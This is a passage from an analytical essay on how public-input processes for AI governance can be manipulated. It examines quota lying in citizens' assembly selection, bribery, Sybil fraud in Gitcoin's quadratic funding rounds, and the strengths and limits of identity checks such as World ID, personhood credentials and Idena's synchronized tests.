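*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a volunteer can gain by lying, using numbers based on a real selection. A panel of ten on climate policy reserves eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. An honest volunteer from the larger group has an 8 in 96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If she says she is less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. She may also take a seat from the group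 the quota was meant to help.

Nobody can check what she really thinks about the climate. A quota for people who distrust AI would have the same problem, although a panel on AI without one could fill up with enthusiasts. The Swiss draw relied on what volunteers had declared about their age, sex, education and politics. An organizer could verify the first three with documents, but not their politics.

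How much a person can gain by lying depends on how the computer spreads the chances of being selected. A widely used rule called Leximin makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This can guarantee a liar a seat, even though the rule sounds fair.

Suppose half the panel must be graduates and half must live in the countryside. Most volunteers are urban graduates. A few are rural graduates or urban people without degrees, and none are rural people without degrees. Rural graduates then have to fill all the rural seats, which uses up the places for graduates, so no urban graduate can get in. If one urban graduate falsely claims to be a rural resident without a degree, any panel that includes her has room for one other urban graduate. Leximin then guarantees her a seat, because that gives the other urban graduates, who had no chance before, the best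 chance of being selected.

Flanigan and colleagues tested several rules on data from eight real selections. Leximin remained easy to exploit even when they made the pool much larger. In the cases they present, a liar didn't need to understand the algorithm and could just claim the most underrepresented answer to every question.

One study found that organizers can limit how much volunteers gain by lying if they make the highest chance of selection in the pool as low as possible. The gain then shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, and no rule can make it shrink faster. But some honest volunteers may have no chance of selection, as happened in all eight datasets.

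Baharav and Flanigan looked for a compromise, which they call Goldilocks. Their rule chooses the selection chances that give the lowest value of

highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

where γ sets how much the organizers care about the lowest chance. With γ at 1, an average chance of 10%, a highest of 30% and a lowest of 2%, the score is 3 + 5 = 8. On real data, Goldilocks usually came close to the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) adds a rule that makes the draw as random as the quotas allow, and proves that it resists lying as well as any rule can under assumptions equivalent to those of Flanigan and colleagues.

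A larger pool also reduces the gain from lying. If the climate assembly had twice as many volunteers of each kind, lying would raise a person's chance of selection from about 4% to 22%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 32. Organizers could also drop the quotas that are most tempting to lie about, but this would make the panel less balanced, and any remaining quotas that correct a skewed pool would still give someone a reason to lie.

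### Organizers who pick their own people

Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven participants for the Irish Citizens' Assembly through his personal connections instead of following the procedure. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia report that activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased.

As a safeguard, organizers can hold the final draw in public. They publish an anonymized list of panels, usually 1,000, that all satisfy the quotas, and then pick one live. A volunteer who appears on 80 of the 1,000 panels can see that her chance is 8%. This makes it hard to favor a friend in the last step, but the public still can't tell whether the invitations went to a random sample. A developer running its own assembly would do well to have someone else hold the list and send the invitations, as the Federal Statistical Office's role in Switzerland suggests.

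### Once the members have their seats

A small panel is hard to flood with fake identities, but it is cheap to bribe because fewer votes decide the outcome. In the earlier example of a vote that passed by 520 to 480, a briber had to change 21 votes. If a panel of 100 supports the same rule by 52 to 48, she has to change only three. If the rule needs the support of 80 members, any 21 can block it.

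She also has to find them, which may not be difficult. Mehr Demokratie's article on the North Rhine-Westphalian assembly gives the names, ages and home towns of three members. They had finished their work by then, but the assembly lasted ten weeks, and a company with a lot at stake would want such details while it was still meeting. The organizers could withhold names until the end and take the final votes by secret ballot, so that a briber couldn't check how the members she paid had voted. The Swiss members agreed to keep their group discussions confidential, which also makes it harder for a briber to check what members did.

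The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing citizens' assembly on AI in Britain. A standing assembly would give someone organizing collusion more time. Regularly drawing new members would reduce that risk, for the same reason that changing the voters makes vote trading harder.

Dropouts can also increase a hostile group's share of a panel. If five of the 40 people recruited in Snohomish County had been working for someone else, they would have made up an eighth of the panel. If all five had stayed while 11 others left, their share would have risen to more than a sixth. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes accounting for dropouts when choosing the panel.

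An attacker who can choose the speakers may not need to place anyone on the panel, because a misleading speaker reaches every member, while a fake participant has only one vote. In Snohomish County, the speakers included university experts on AI, a law professor, a city councillor who also worked for Dell Technologies, and Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace. A former prime minister of Norway spoke because she "happened to be in town". There's no sign that any of them misled the members, but two of them worked in the technology industry, and the members had to rely on the speakers for much of what they learned.

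Hleileh's own account is somewhat reassuring. He said the members asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision and what happens to their data if a vendor is sold, questions he didn't usually hear in government technology circles. He thought they could ask freely because they had no budget or position to protect. Good questions make a panel harder to mislead, but members can't ask about something they don't know exists.

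The choice of organizer matters for the same reason. The Swiss assembly met at an AI research center, and its members called for long-term research funding. They may well have reached that view on their own, since universities were already the institutions survey respondents trusted most. But if an assembly held at OpenAI's offices proposed giving OpenAI more money, few people would be persuaded. The Swiss center worked with the University of Geneva and left the design to Demoscan, an association that specializes in such processes. Researchers checked whether the North Rhine-Westphalian assembly met quality standards, and five foundations helped pay for the one in Snohomish County. A developer could also arrange outside funding and monitoring, which are useful protections, but someone would still have to choose the monitors.

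### Everyone who was not drawn

The drawback of this protection is that almost nobody takes part. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. If OpenAI drew 1,000 of them, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. An honest disability-rights group could no longer email its members and bring 200 of them into the process, because random selection would shut them out along with the 200 invented people.

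A random panel may include no one from a small group. If one person in 200 has a particular disability, a panel of 100 chosen purely at random has about a 61% chance of including no one who has it. Organizers could reserve a seat, but each such quota gives people another reason to lie about who they are. Even a minority with its fair share of seats can lose every vote, however much its members care about the outcome. But they get several days to persuade the other panelists, which an online vote doesn't offer.

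The Snohomish County Council answered that open processes aren't as open as they look, because they mostly attract active and vocal interest groups. That is a fair criticism of public hearings, but a weaker one of a vote in which millions of people might take part. It also won't satisfy someone who wanted a say and never got an invitation.

Others object that assemblies take power from elected representatives. Democracy Technologies reports that such arguments helped persuade the British Labour Party to drop its plan for citizens' assemblies. Maarten Demarsin, an organizer of the Belgian panel, replied that the panel was not meant to replace legislators. Limiting an assembly's power answers the objection, but members may resent the limits. In DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore recalls a member of the French assembly on the end of life asking why it had less power than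 the earlier one on climate. Giving an assembly real power would also give outsiders more reason to bribe its members.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore tries to combine mass participation with selection by lot. She would start with the AI companies, because they can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. The companies would use their models to ask users what AI should do and never do, and turn the answers into an interim draft within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments face consequences for ignoring.

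She would prefer to start with in-person assemblies, but fears there isn't time. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because the participants might not be representative. She compares it to early constitutions that men wrote without women and that later generations corrected.

Fake accounts are a separate problem from unrepresentative users, and her first stage would be vulnerable to them because anyone who can open an account could presumably answer. The companies would also control the questions unless someone else wrote them. A final assembly could remove a bad rule that fake users had pushed into the draft, but its members would find it harder to restore a good rule that fake users had kept out, because they might never hear of it.

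## How cheap false identities were in quadratic funding rounds

Open sign-up has had one long trial with real money at stake, Gitcoin Grants, which has let almost anyone with an account donate in its quadratic funding rounds since February 2019. Gitcoin's reports record how many accounts looked fake, how it tried to catch them, and how often it probably blocked real people by mistake.

### What another account is worth

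If one account gives a project $100, the matching pool adds nothing. If a donor instead splits the $100 among 100 accounts that give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, and the pool has to supply $9,900 of that. In general, M dollars split evenly among n accounts earn a match of (n − 1)M dollars. A donor who secretly runs the project also gets her own $100 back.

Even if the pool pays only a tenth of each match, the 100 accounts earn $990. Each extra account adds $10, so opening more is profitable as long as each costs less than $10. If the attacker starts with $1,000 instead of $100, each extra account adds $100.

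An attacker can also split a project into several small ones, each with its own set of donors, as *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) describes. Software that looks for a single project with a suspicious group of donors is then less likely to detect the attack.

### Why fees don't prevent splitting

Some designers of blockchain votes have hoped that fees would make splitting too expensive. *Concave is the New Linear* tests this idea. In its model, a wallet (a blockchain account) gets votes according to how many tokens it holds. Anyone can open as many wallets as they like, at the same cost each. The attacker has a fixed budget and wants as many votes as possible.

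Suppose it costs c tokens to open a wallet and vote from it. Under quadratic voting, a wallet holding x tokens casts √x votes and uses up x + c tokens of the budget. The attacker gets the most votes per token when x equals c, so she should put as much into each wallet as it costs to use. With a budget of a tokens, she gets

a / (2√c)

votes, leaving aside any one-time costs. If she has 10,000 tokens and each wallet costs one token, she opens 5,000 wallets, puts one token in each, and casts 5,000 votes. Someone who keeps 10,000 tokens in a single wallet casts 100. Making wallets a hundred times as expensive cuts the attacker's votes only to a tenth, or 500.

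Her votes therefore grow in proportion to her wealth, which is what quadratic voting was supposed to prevent. The paper proves that an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to her tokens under any rule that gives wallets votes based on their balances. A fee that rose with each wallet a person opened could stop her, but the organizers would have to know which wallets were hers to charge it.

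The researchers then estimated what an attack would cost, using the ten most recent votes at each of five blockchain organizations as of April 2026. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on how to run it, matching the votes of everyone who took part would cost an average of $302.6 million if each token carried one vote. Under quadratic voting, $74,900 spread over many wallets would be enough, while the same sum in a single wallet would supply about 1/259 of the votes needed.

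These figures describe a worst case. They assume that honest token holders would each keep using one wallet, although they would also gain by splitting their tokens, and that an attack wouldn't draw more voters. But a public-input process that gives out free credits could be even easier to rig, because every fake account adds 100 credits, while an attacker on Uniswap has to divide tokens she already owns.

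### Gitcoin's record

Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, from mid-2020, reported "an unprecedented amount of attempted collusion" and other fraud in a round with 1,526 donors and $175,000 in matching money. His examples included a blatant attempt at bribery, someone impersonating a project, and many donations funded from a single address. He asked how much of the abuse could be stopped by software, because he thought quadratic funding would not be a very good mechanism if people had to judge every case at great expense.

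In Round 9, in March 2021, software flagged 1,995 of more than 11,500 donors, according to Gitcoin (2022), already too many to judge case by case. Removing their donations would have shifted $33,014 in matching money from some projects to others. Gitcoin hadn't had time to investigate, and it pointed out that donations that look fraudulent may not be. It therefore calculated each project's match with and without the flagged donations and paid whichever was higher, which added about $33,000 to the $500,000 it had planned to pay. It did not name the affected projects, since some might have had nothing to do with the suspicious accounts.

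Gitcoin used the term "fraud tax" for the amount of matching money that flagged donors shifted. After Round 11, its stewards (the community representatives who approve payouts) voted to stop paying the tax and to block the flagged accounts instead, so that donations from those accounts no longer earned a match.

The table gives Gitcoin's own figures, mostly from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* and Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*.

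| Round | Flagged donors | Flagged donations | Matching money shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (March 2021) | 1,995 of over 11,500 | 26,911 of over 168,000 | $33,014 |
| 10 (mid-2021) | 1,270 (8.9%) | About 31,000 (9.6%) | $14,350 |
| 11 (September 2021) | 853 of 16,597 | 29,300 of 441,644 | $5,787 |
| 12 (December 2021) | 8,100 of 27,260 | 115,000 of 482,293 | Not reported |
| 13 (March 2022) | 2,071 of 16,651 | 23,951 of 306,898 | Not reported |
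| 14 (June 2022) | 16,073 of 44,886 | 167,988 of 623,400 | $879,000 |
| 15 (September 2022) | 9,176 of 39,758 | 155,683 of 465,267 | $285,000 |

The reports sometimes give different figures. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* lists 1,486 flagged donors for Round 9, and the Round 15 report counts 150 fewer donors in Round 14 than the Round 14 report does. The larger numbers are consistent enough to show that by 2022, Gitcoin was flagging between an eighth and about a third of its donors.

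The $879,000 and $285,000 measure how much the matches changed when Gitcoin removed the flagged accounts. Gitcoin describes these sums as fraud that it mitigated or prevented, but some of the accounts belonged to real people, and removing their donations shifted money away from projects that deserved it.

Some of the fraud was clearly organized. In Round 15, Gitcoin's fraud team found a ring of 33 projects with $250,000 in total matching. After the team removed the flagged donors, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000 each. Gitcoin thought this fit a pattern of a few bad actors taking money from many projects.

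On average, though, flagged accounts in that round made 17 donations of about $1.45 each, while the other accounts made ten of about $3.50. Someone trying to enrich one project would have little reason to spread their money so thinly.

### Donors who wanted free tokens

Many of these donors were probably hoping for an airdrop, the free tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give to early supporters. In February 2021, the project Maskbook gave tokens to people who had donated to it through Gitcoin. During Round 9, the following month, Gitcoin found accounts making small donations from many addresses, apparently with scripts, in the hope of collecting future airdrops.

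Some people also recruited others to donate. In Round 13, reviewers noticed a sudden rise in fake accounts, and the fraud team found a video in which a user encouraged viewers to open several accounts and donate in the hope of receiving airdrops. Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief* says a simultaneous rise in traffic from China supports a link between the video and the fake accounts, but treats the link as a hypothesis. In Round 14, the team found that someone had paid influencers to say that a project was likely to reward its donors.

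Under Gitcoin's rules, donating to the same project from several accounts is an identity attack, but using one account in the hope of an airdrop is not. The two can be hard to tell apart. The head of the fraud team acknowledged that some of the people it had flagged as airdrop hunters were just new users. The 16,073 accounts flagged in Round 14 may therefore include some whose owners were not trying to steal from the matching pool.

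A donor hoping for tokens raised a project's match as much as a donor who wanted to support the project. Because airdrop hunters chose projects that seemed likely to issue tokens, rather than donating equally to all of them, those projects received larger matches.

### How Gitcoin decided who was fake

By Round 12, Gitcoin was using human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model developed by BlockScience, an engineering firm, to look for fake accounts. If a reviewer had examined an account and was confident about it, Gitcoin accepted the reviewer's judgment. Otherwise, it applied a fixed rule if one fitted. It used the model for the remaining accounts, and the model was trained on the reviewers' judgments and the rules.

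Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a guide for people who run funding rounds, lists some warning signs of false identities, including donations with suspiciously regular times or amounts, donors who support only one project, and two projects that share the same group of donors. Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A newsletter, for example, could send hundreds of readers to the same project within an hour.

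Gitcoin could also choose how aggressive the model should be, and set it to 30%. According to its Round 11 report (Gitcoin, 2022), a setting of 50% would catch the most fakes but block more real people, while a setting near zero would rarely block anyone by mistake but miss more fakes.

Reviewers judged random samples of accounts to estimate how well the system worked. Based on their judgments, an estimated 2,453 donors in Round 13 were fake. The system flagged 2,071, so it missed at least 382. In Round 14, the estimate was 9,916 fake donors, but the system flagged 16,073. Even if it caught every fake, about 38% of its flags were wrong by the reviewers' standards. With sampling uncertainty, that minimum is between 30% and 47%.

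Gitcoin blamed the excess partly on a cut in human review. In Round 13, it paid 37 reviewers $17,050 for 12,000 evaluations. In Round 14, it paid ten reviewers $3,000 for 3,000 evaluations, and the model relied more heavily on the fixed rules. Only 641 of the 16,073 flags came directly from reviewers. Gitcoin estimated that the cut saved $10,000 to $15,000 over the season and left 4,833 flags less certain than they could have been.

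Evaluating every donor in Round 14 once, at $1 each, would have cost about $45,000, or a twentieth of the money that the flags shifted. A single reviewer can be wrong, but even several reviews of each doubtful account would have cost little compared with the amount at stake.

Reviewers can't settle how many accounts were fake, because they also have to guess from patterns. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* says "there is no answer sheet". Gitcoin did test its methods on one set of accounts it was confident were honest and another it was confident were fake, but a method can do well on obvious cases and still fail on accounts that are hard to judge.

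### Scores that attackers could earn

Gitcoin also tried to discourage fake accounts by increasing the match for donors who linked other accounts to prove they were real. In Round 14, donations from someone who linked no accounts got half the standard match, and linking enough accounts could raise this to one and a half times the standard. Gitcoin Passport, a tool introduced during that round, collected these links as "stamps" and turned them into a score.

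Attackers also collected Passport stamps. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58% of the donors Gitcoin blocked in Round 15 had a Passport. About 20,000 people used one in that round, roughly half the number of donors, so blocked donors were at least as likely to have a Passport as everyone else. Nearly all Passports included a Twitter account, but fewer than half of those accounts had posted more than ten tweets. Gitcoin noted that black-market sellers offer such accounts in bulk, though some honest users may have done only the minimum.

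Raising the required score would have shut out more fakes, but also more newcomers. According to Gitcoin's analysis, a newcomer looks a lot like a cheap fake, while a skilled attacker looks like an experienced user. The number of accounts sharing an internet address was among the more useful clues. The analysis suggested treating accounts that shared an address with no others as newcomers, and those with a count of three or more as airdrop hunters. That rule could easily mistake students in a dormitory or a family using one connection for airdrop hunters.

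### What Gitcoin changed

In Round 15, Gitcoin replaced BlockScience's model with several scores that it could combine in different ways. One forum member responded that Gitcoin should assume every detection method will become less effective as attackers learn to get around it. In 2023, Gitcoin required a minimum Passport score, stopped matching donations under $1, and traced suspected rings by hand.

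Gitcoin then stopped blocking donors by methods that outsiders couldn't check. According to its *GG19 Program Round Results*, Round 19 was the first in years without such blocking. Gitcoin relied instead on Passport and on a formula that gives less matching money to donations from donors who behave alike. From Round 20, it also used a model that scores a wallet by its past transactions, so donors no longer had to collect Passport stamps. Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) says that the model sometimes misclassifies new users with little history as fake.

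Gitcoin's round 23, in spring 2025, had 9,991 donors, who gave $95,278. The matching pool added $600,000, more than $6 for every dollar donated, so there was still plenty to gain by cheating. Gitcoin removed two projects from matching because they had rewarded their donors. A forum member then alleged that other projects were sending money through intermediate wallets to donors with good scores, who gave nearly all of it back. Gitcoin replied that it was investigating.

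In October 2025, Gitcoin and another funding platform, Giveth, held two quadratic funding rounds with a combined pool of $300,000. Donors needed either enough stamps or a good score from the wallet model, and their donations had to be worth more than $1. The organizers found fake donors who had passed these checks, but left the results unchanged because, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), removing those donors would have had no practical effect on the matches.

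The new checks can reduce matching funds for projects with real supporters. One project in those rounds said it ranked fifth in the amount donated and 13th in the number of donors, but only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for matching. The organizers didn't say how many of the other donors they thought were fake, and some may have been real people who lacked the required score.

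Gitcoin now also distributes money in other ways. In the largest part of its October 2025 program, it assigned $200,000 to quadratic funding and $350,000 to a system that combined prediction markets with the judgments of 50 evaluators.

The answer to Buterin's 2020 question is therefore fairly encouraging, since Gitcoin can now run a round without examining every suspicious donor. But the two rounds in October 2025 had only 1,028 and 328 donors, compared with 44,886 in Round 14, and offered less money. We can't tell from these results whether the defenses would work in a much larger round, or how many skilled attackers went unnoticed.

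### When the prize is influence

Most airdrop hunters would have no reason to join an unpaid vote on how a chatbot should behave, so Gitcoin's figures don't mean that a quarter or a third of its participants would be fake. Paying people to take part, as survey companies usually do, would give the same kind of person a reason to open several accounts. But those accounts might vote more or less at random, which would do less harm than a campaign to pass one rule.

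Someone who wanted to pass a rule could find it cheaper to attack a vote than a funding round. Flagged donors in Round 15 gave about $25 each on average. Donating from 41 accounts would cost about $1,000 at that rate, but an attacker who needed 41 accounts to reverse a close vote wouldn't have to donate anything. The votes also wouldn't leave a money trail like the one in Round 6, where investigators could see that many donations came from one address.

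An online vote by the Stellar Community Fund, which supports projects on the Stellar blockchain, shows how quickly accounts can appear. The organizers removed 376 of the 671 voters in the nomination round. *SCF Round 5 Finals Postmortem* reports that 4,137 accounts voted in the final and that the organizers spent several days and nights sorting through them.

The size of the matching pool also limits how much anyone can gain from a funding round, but there is no such limit on what someone can gain by influencing a rule. A company that would lose $10 million a year under a copyright rule could sensibly spend far more to defeat it than anyone could take from a $300,000 pool. Even in Gitcoin's rounds, money wasn't always the only prize. In Round 6, a fund for a proposed change to Ethereum's fees received $35,578 in matching, and Buterin treated the result as a credible sign that the community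 supported the change. If developers act on signs like that, fake donors can influence policy as well as take money.

Gitcoin's great advantage was that it could investigate before paying anyone. An AI developer could likewise publish provisional results and delay any change to its models while it checked the voters. But it would have no payment to withhold from an attacker, who would lose only some cheap accounts and could try again. If the developer discovered the fraud after training a model on the resulting rule, it might have to retrain it.

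The developer also couldn't copy Gitcoin's compromise from Round 9, which was to pay each project the higher of two amounts. That cost Gitcoin about $33,000 and let it avoid deciding which donors were real. When a rule passes only if the suspicious votes are counted, the developer has to either adopt it or not.

Wrongly blocking people can do more damage in a vote, too. Suppose a rule has 520 real supporters and 480 real opponents, and the software mistakenly removes 100 people. If it removes 50 from each side, the rule still passes. If it removes 71 supporters and 29 opponents, the rule fails by 451 to 449. This imbalance is quite possible because newcomers are more likely to be blocked and may want different things. In Round 15, new users tended to fund projects on climate, diversity and education, while experienced users preferred cryptocurrency advocacy and software. A detector that disproportionately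 blocks newcomers could therefore tilt a vote unintentionally.

An AI developer would also find it harder than Gitcoin did to persuade people that it had removed the right accounts. Gitcoin had no obvious reason to favor one software project over another, and it still came to rely on methods that outsiders could check. A developer that used a secret algorithm to discard votes for a costly safety rule would seem to be protecting its profits, even if every discarded vote was fake. But if it published the algorithm, attackers could learn how to avoid it.

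In the Round 14 report, the head of Gitcoin's fraud team compared two ways of dealing with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. Strict identity checks might give 20 people a full say and another 20 a partial one. Letting everyone in and looking for fakes afterward might remove 13 fakes and two real people, leaving 78 real people and seven fakes. The report seems to lean toward the more open approach, which is reasonable for dividing up money because seven fakes would probably shift only part of the pool. But if the 78 people supported a rule by 42 to 36, seven fake votes against it would defeat it. A developer holding a vote therefore has a stronger reason than Gitcoin did to check identities first, even though this would keep some real people out.

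## Whether identity checks can keep out duplicate people and language models

A developer that wants to check identities before a vote must decide whom to trust to do it. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, showed that a system can do little to verify identities without a trusted authority. He considered networks of computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. Without such an authority, a computer can test unfamiliar computers itself or rely on checks by other computers.

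Two strangers can prove they are separate people only by doing something that one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. If an attacker's machine is ten times as powerful as the weakest one the system has to admit, she can pass as ten members. If the system tests newcomers one after another, she can reuse the same machine to pass as any number of members.

Having existing members vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as she likes. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, she doesn't need those first ten identities. She can present a different identity to each group of ten members and get 100 accepted.

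Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources and tests that everyone takes at once. People come closer to meeting them than computers do, because even the richest person can be in only one place at a time, whereas one company may own a million times as much computing power as another.

He also warned that systems with no obvious authority often depend on a hidden one. A network that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns them. Gitcoin's account scores likewise relied on Twitter and other companies to limit fake accounts.

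### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What a false pass takes | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Someone has a real person's details | A stolen scan or a willing lender | People without papers, or who won't share them |
| Iris scan | These eyes have not enrolled before | A paid stranger, or a fooled scanner | People far from a scanner, or who refuse |
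| Vouching by acquaintances | Existing members accept this person | A few dishonest members | People who know no members |
| Simultaneous test | Someone was paying attention at that moment | A paid helper for each account, or software that can pass | People who are asleep, at work or unable to do the test |

A scan of a driver's license proves little if thieves can buy the same scan. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a breach allegedly traced to IDScan.net, a company that checks such documents. Every organizer that stores scans creates another target for thieves.

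Stolen personal details can also let a thief into someone else's existing account. Torpey (2026), in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*, describes an attack on nearly 500 American users of Polymarket, a prediction market. Anyone who tried to open an account with an existing trader's details, such as a Social Security number, reportedly got access to that trader's account. If a public-input process had the same flaw, a thief could vote as people who had already passed the identity check.

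Matching people to official records can turn away far more honest people than impostors. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested this kind of matching for Pew Research Center on 11,114 people who took an online survey in November 2024. Only 49% agreed to give their name and address, and Pew found 73% of those in a national file of registered voters. Keeping only the matches would have removed 64% of the sample.

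The data from respondents who matched were slightly worse than the data from the full sample. Before matching, 7% of respondents had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which hardly anyone answering truthfully would do. Among those who matched, the share was 12%. Most people who withheld their names were genuine, and some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match, though perhaps not their own.

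World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses biometrics instead of identity documents. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, then issues them a World ID. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World began offering all of Zoom's business customers a way for people on calls to prove they aren't deepfakes. World is also offering to put Orbs in clients' offices. Some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's token. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports the launch of similar tools for banks.

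If OpenAI used World ID for a vote on ChatGPT's rules, World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded, would decide who counted as a person. Even if World did this perfectly, people who lost the vote would have an obvious reason to doubt the result.

World expects in its white paper that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb, but paying someone to look into one is easier. In May 2023, TechCrunch reported that sellers in China were offering World IDs for $30 or less, and the project acknowledged that people had taken money to sign up for IDs that then went to other people's phones. The Orb's check for duplicates would not stop this, because each ID would belong to a different pair of eyes. At $30 each, the 41 votes needed to overturn a 520 to 480 result would cost $1,230.

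People trade other verified accounts too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman, a researcher whose company sells fraud detection, found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Many respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

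Vouching requires neither documents nor scanners. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that rely on people's judgment of one another instead of certificates from an outside authority. This can work well in a village or a club, but a developer that wants to hear from the public would start with a few people it had picked itself, and someone who knew none of them could not join.

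### How to prove uniqueness without giving a name

Some people will refuse any check that connects their name to their views on sexual content or politics. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that avoids this problem by letting someone show a website that she is a real person without disclosing anything else about herself (a16z crypto, *On AI & personhood credentials*). The issuer gives each person only one credential, and websites cannot use it to trace her from one site to another.

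One common design starts with an issuer, such as a government office. Suppose Maria goes to the office, which checks that she is a real person and hasn't enrolled before. Her phone creates a long secret number and gives the office a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. The office adds the scrambled number to a public list.

When Maria joins a vote on AI rules, her phone sends the organizers a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she knows the secret behind one of the numbers on a list, without revealing which one. If the list has a million numbers, the organizers learn only that she is one of a million people.

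She could still vote twice, because the organizers wouldn't recognize her. To prevent this, her phone also sends a tag:

tag = H(secret, name of the vote)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input and is practically impossible to reverse. The proof shows that Maria calculated the tag correctly. If she tries to vote again, the phone produces the same tag and the organizers reject the second ballot. If she uses her credential on a dating site, the site's name produces a different tag. Nobody can tell from the tags that they belong to the same person, even if the office, the dating site and the organizers compare their records.

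If the organizers use the same name every year, they can link all of Maria's votes and perhaps guess who she is, but if they change it every year, they can't recognize someone they banned for cheating. The credential also doesn't hide her internet address or her writing style.

If a vote accepts credentials from five offices that don't compare their lists, one person can vote five times. If it accepts credentials from only one, that office decides who may vote. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also starts with credentials from trusted authorities. Its cryptography limits what an authority can learn about people, but someone still has to certify that each identity belongs to a different person, which Douceur thought a system could not do without.

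Anonymity also makes rented votes harder to find. If 400 people gave one company their credentials, the organizers would see 400 valid tags with no apparent connection.

### Idena's verified puppets

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, let people earn money by proving they were human. It aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward, without collecting documents or scanning eyes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces what happened to the network.

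Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same moment. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other participants. Each puzzle was a set of photographs that told a story in one arrangement but not in another. A few unusually quick people may have managed two accounts, or very rarely three, but bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, which ended in May 2022.

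Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, and doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer therefore had to worry that the seller had kept a copy of the key.

Operators got around this by paying people to take the tests and keeping the keys themselves. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering when those people don't know about the keys or don't understand what they are for, and can't hold the operator to account. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work. Median wages were roughly $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay well above the local rate and keep most of the reward.

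In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to do this. An Indonesian operator, who had been asking for improvements to the mobile app, turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children. Idena added watermarks to the puzzles to warn participants, but they had little effect. Some participants probably couldn't read the warnings, and others had no reason to care.

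In March 2021, Idena decided to let operators pool accounts openly, so that everyone could at least see the pools. This also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% to 61%, while the share outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues traced the 31 largest pools to 23 operators, who controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of the operators controlled about 19% of the accounts. Many accounts made transfers at the same moment, often to the same address, which suggested that the operators held the accounts' keys.

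Whether the account holders were puppets is less certain, because some may have knowingly hired an operator to handle the technical work. The researchers argue that such a large service would have left advertisements and customer complaints, and they found neither. That inference is reasonable, but they didn't interview the account holders. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

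Idena gave a pool only one vote however many accounts it contained, so the operators did not control 40% of the votes. In May 2022, the large pools had 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. The operators could have left their pools and regained their votes after three more rounds of tests, but they apparently preferred the money.

An operator in a public-input process has no such reason to give up votes. If the three largest operators controlled 190 of 1,000 votes and worked together, their opponents would need 501 of the other 810 votes, or 62%, for a majority. If all 23 operators worked together and controlled 400 votes, their opponents would need 84% of the rest.

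A secret ballot doesn't prevent vote buying when the buyer holds the voter's key and casts the vote himself. It would help to make people vote in person and to avoid paying them to get verified, though someone who wanted to influence a rule could still pay them.

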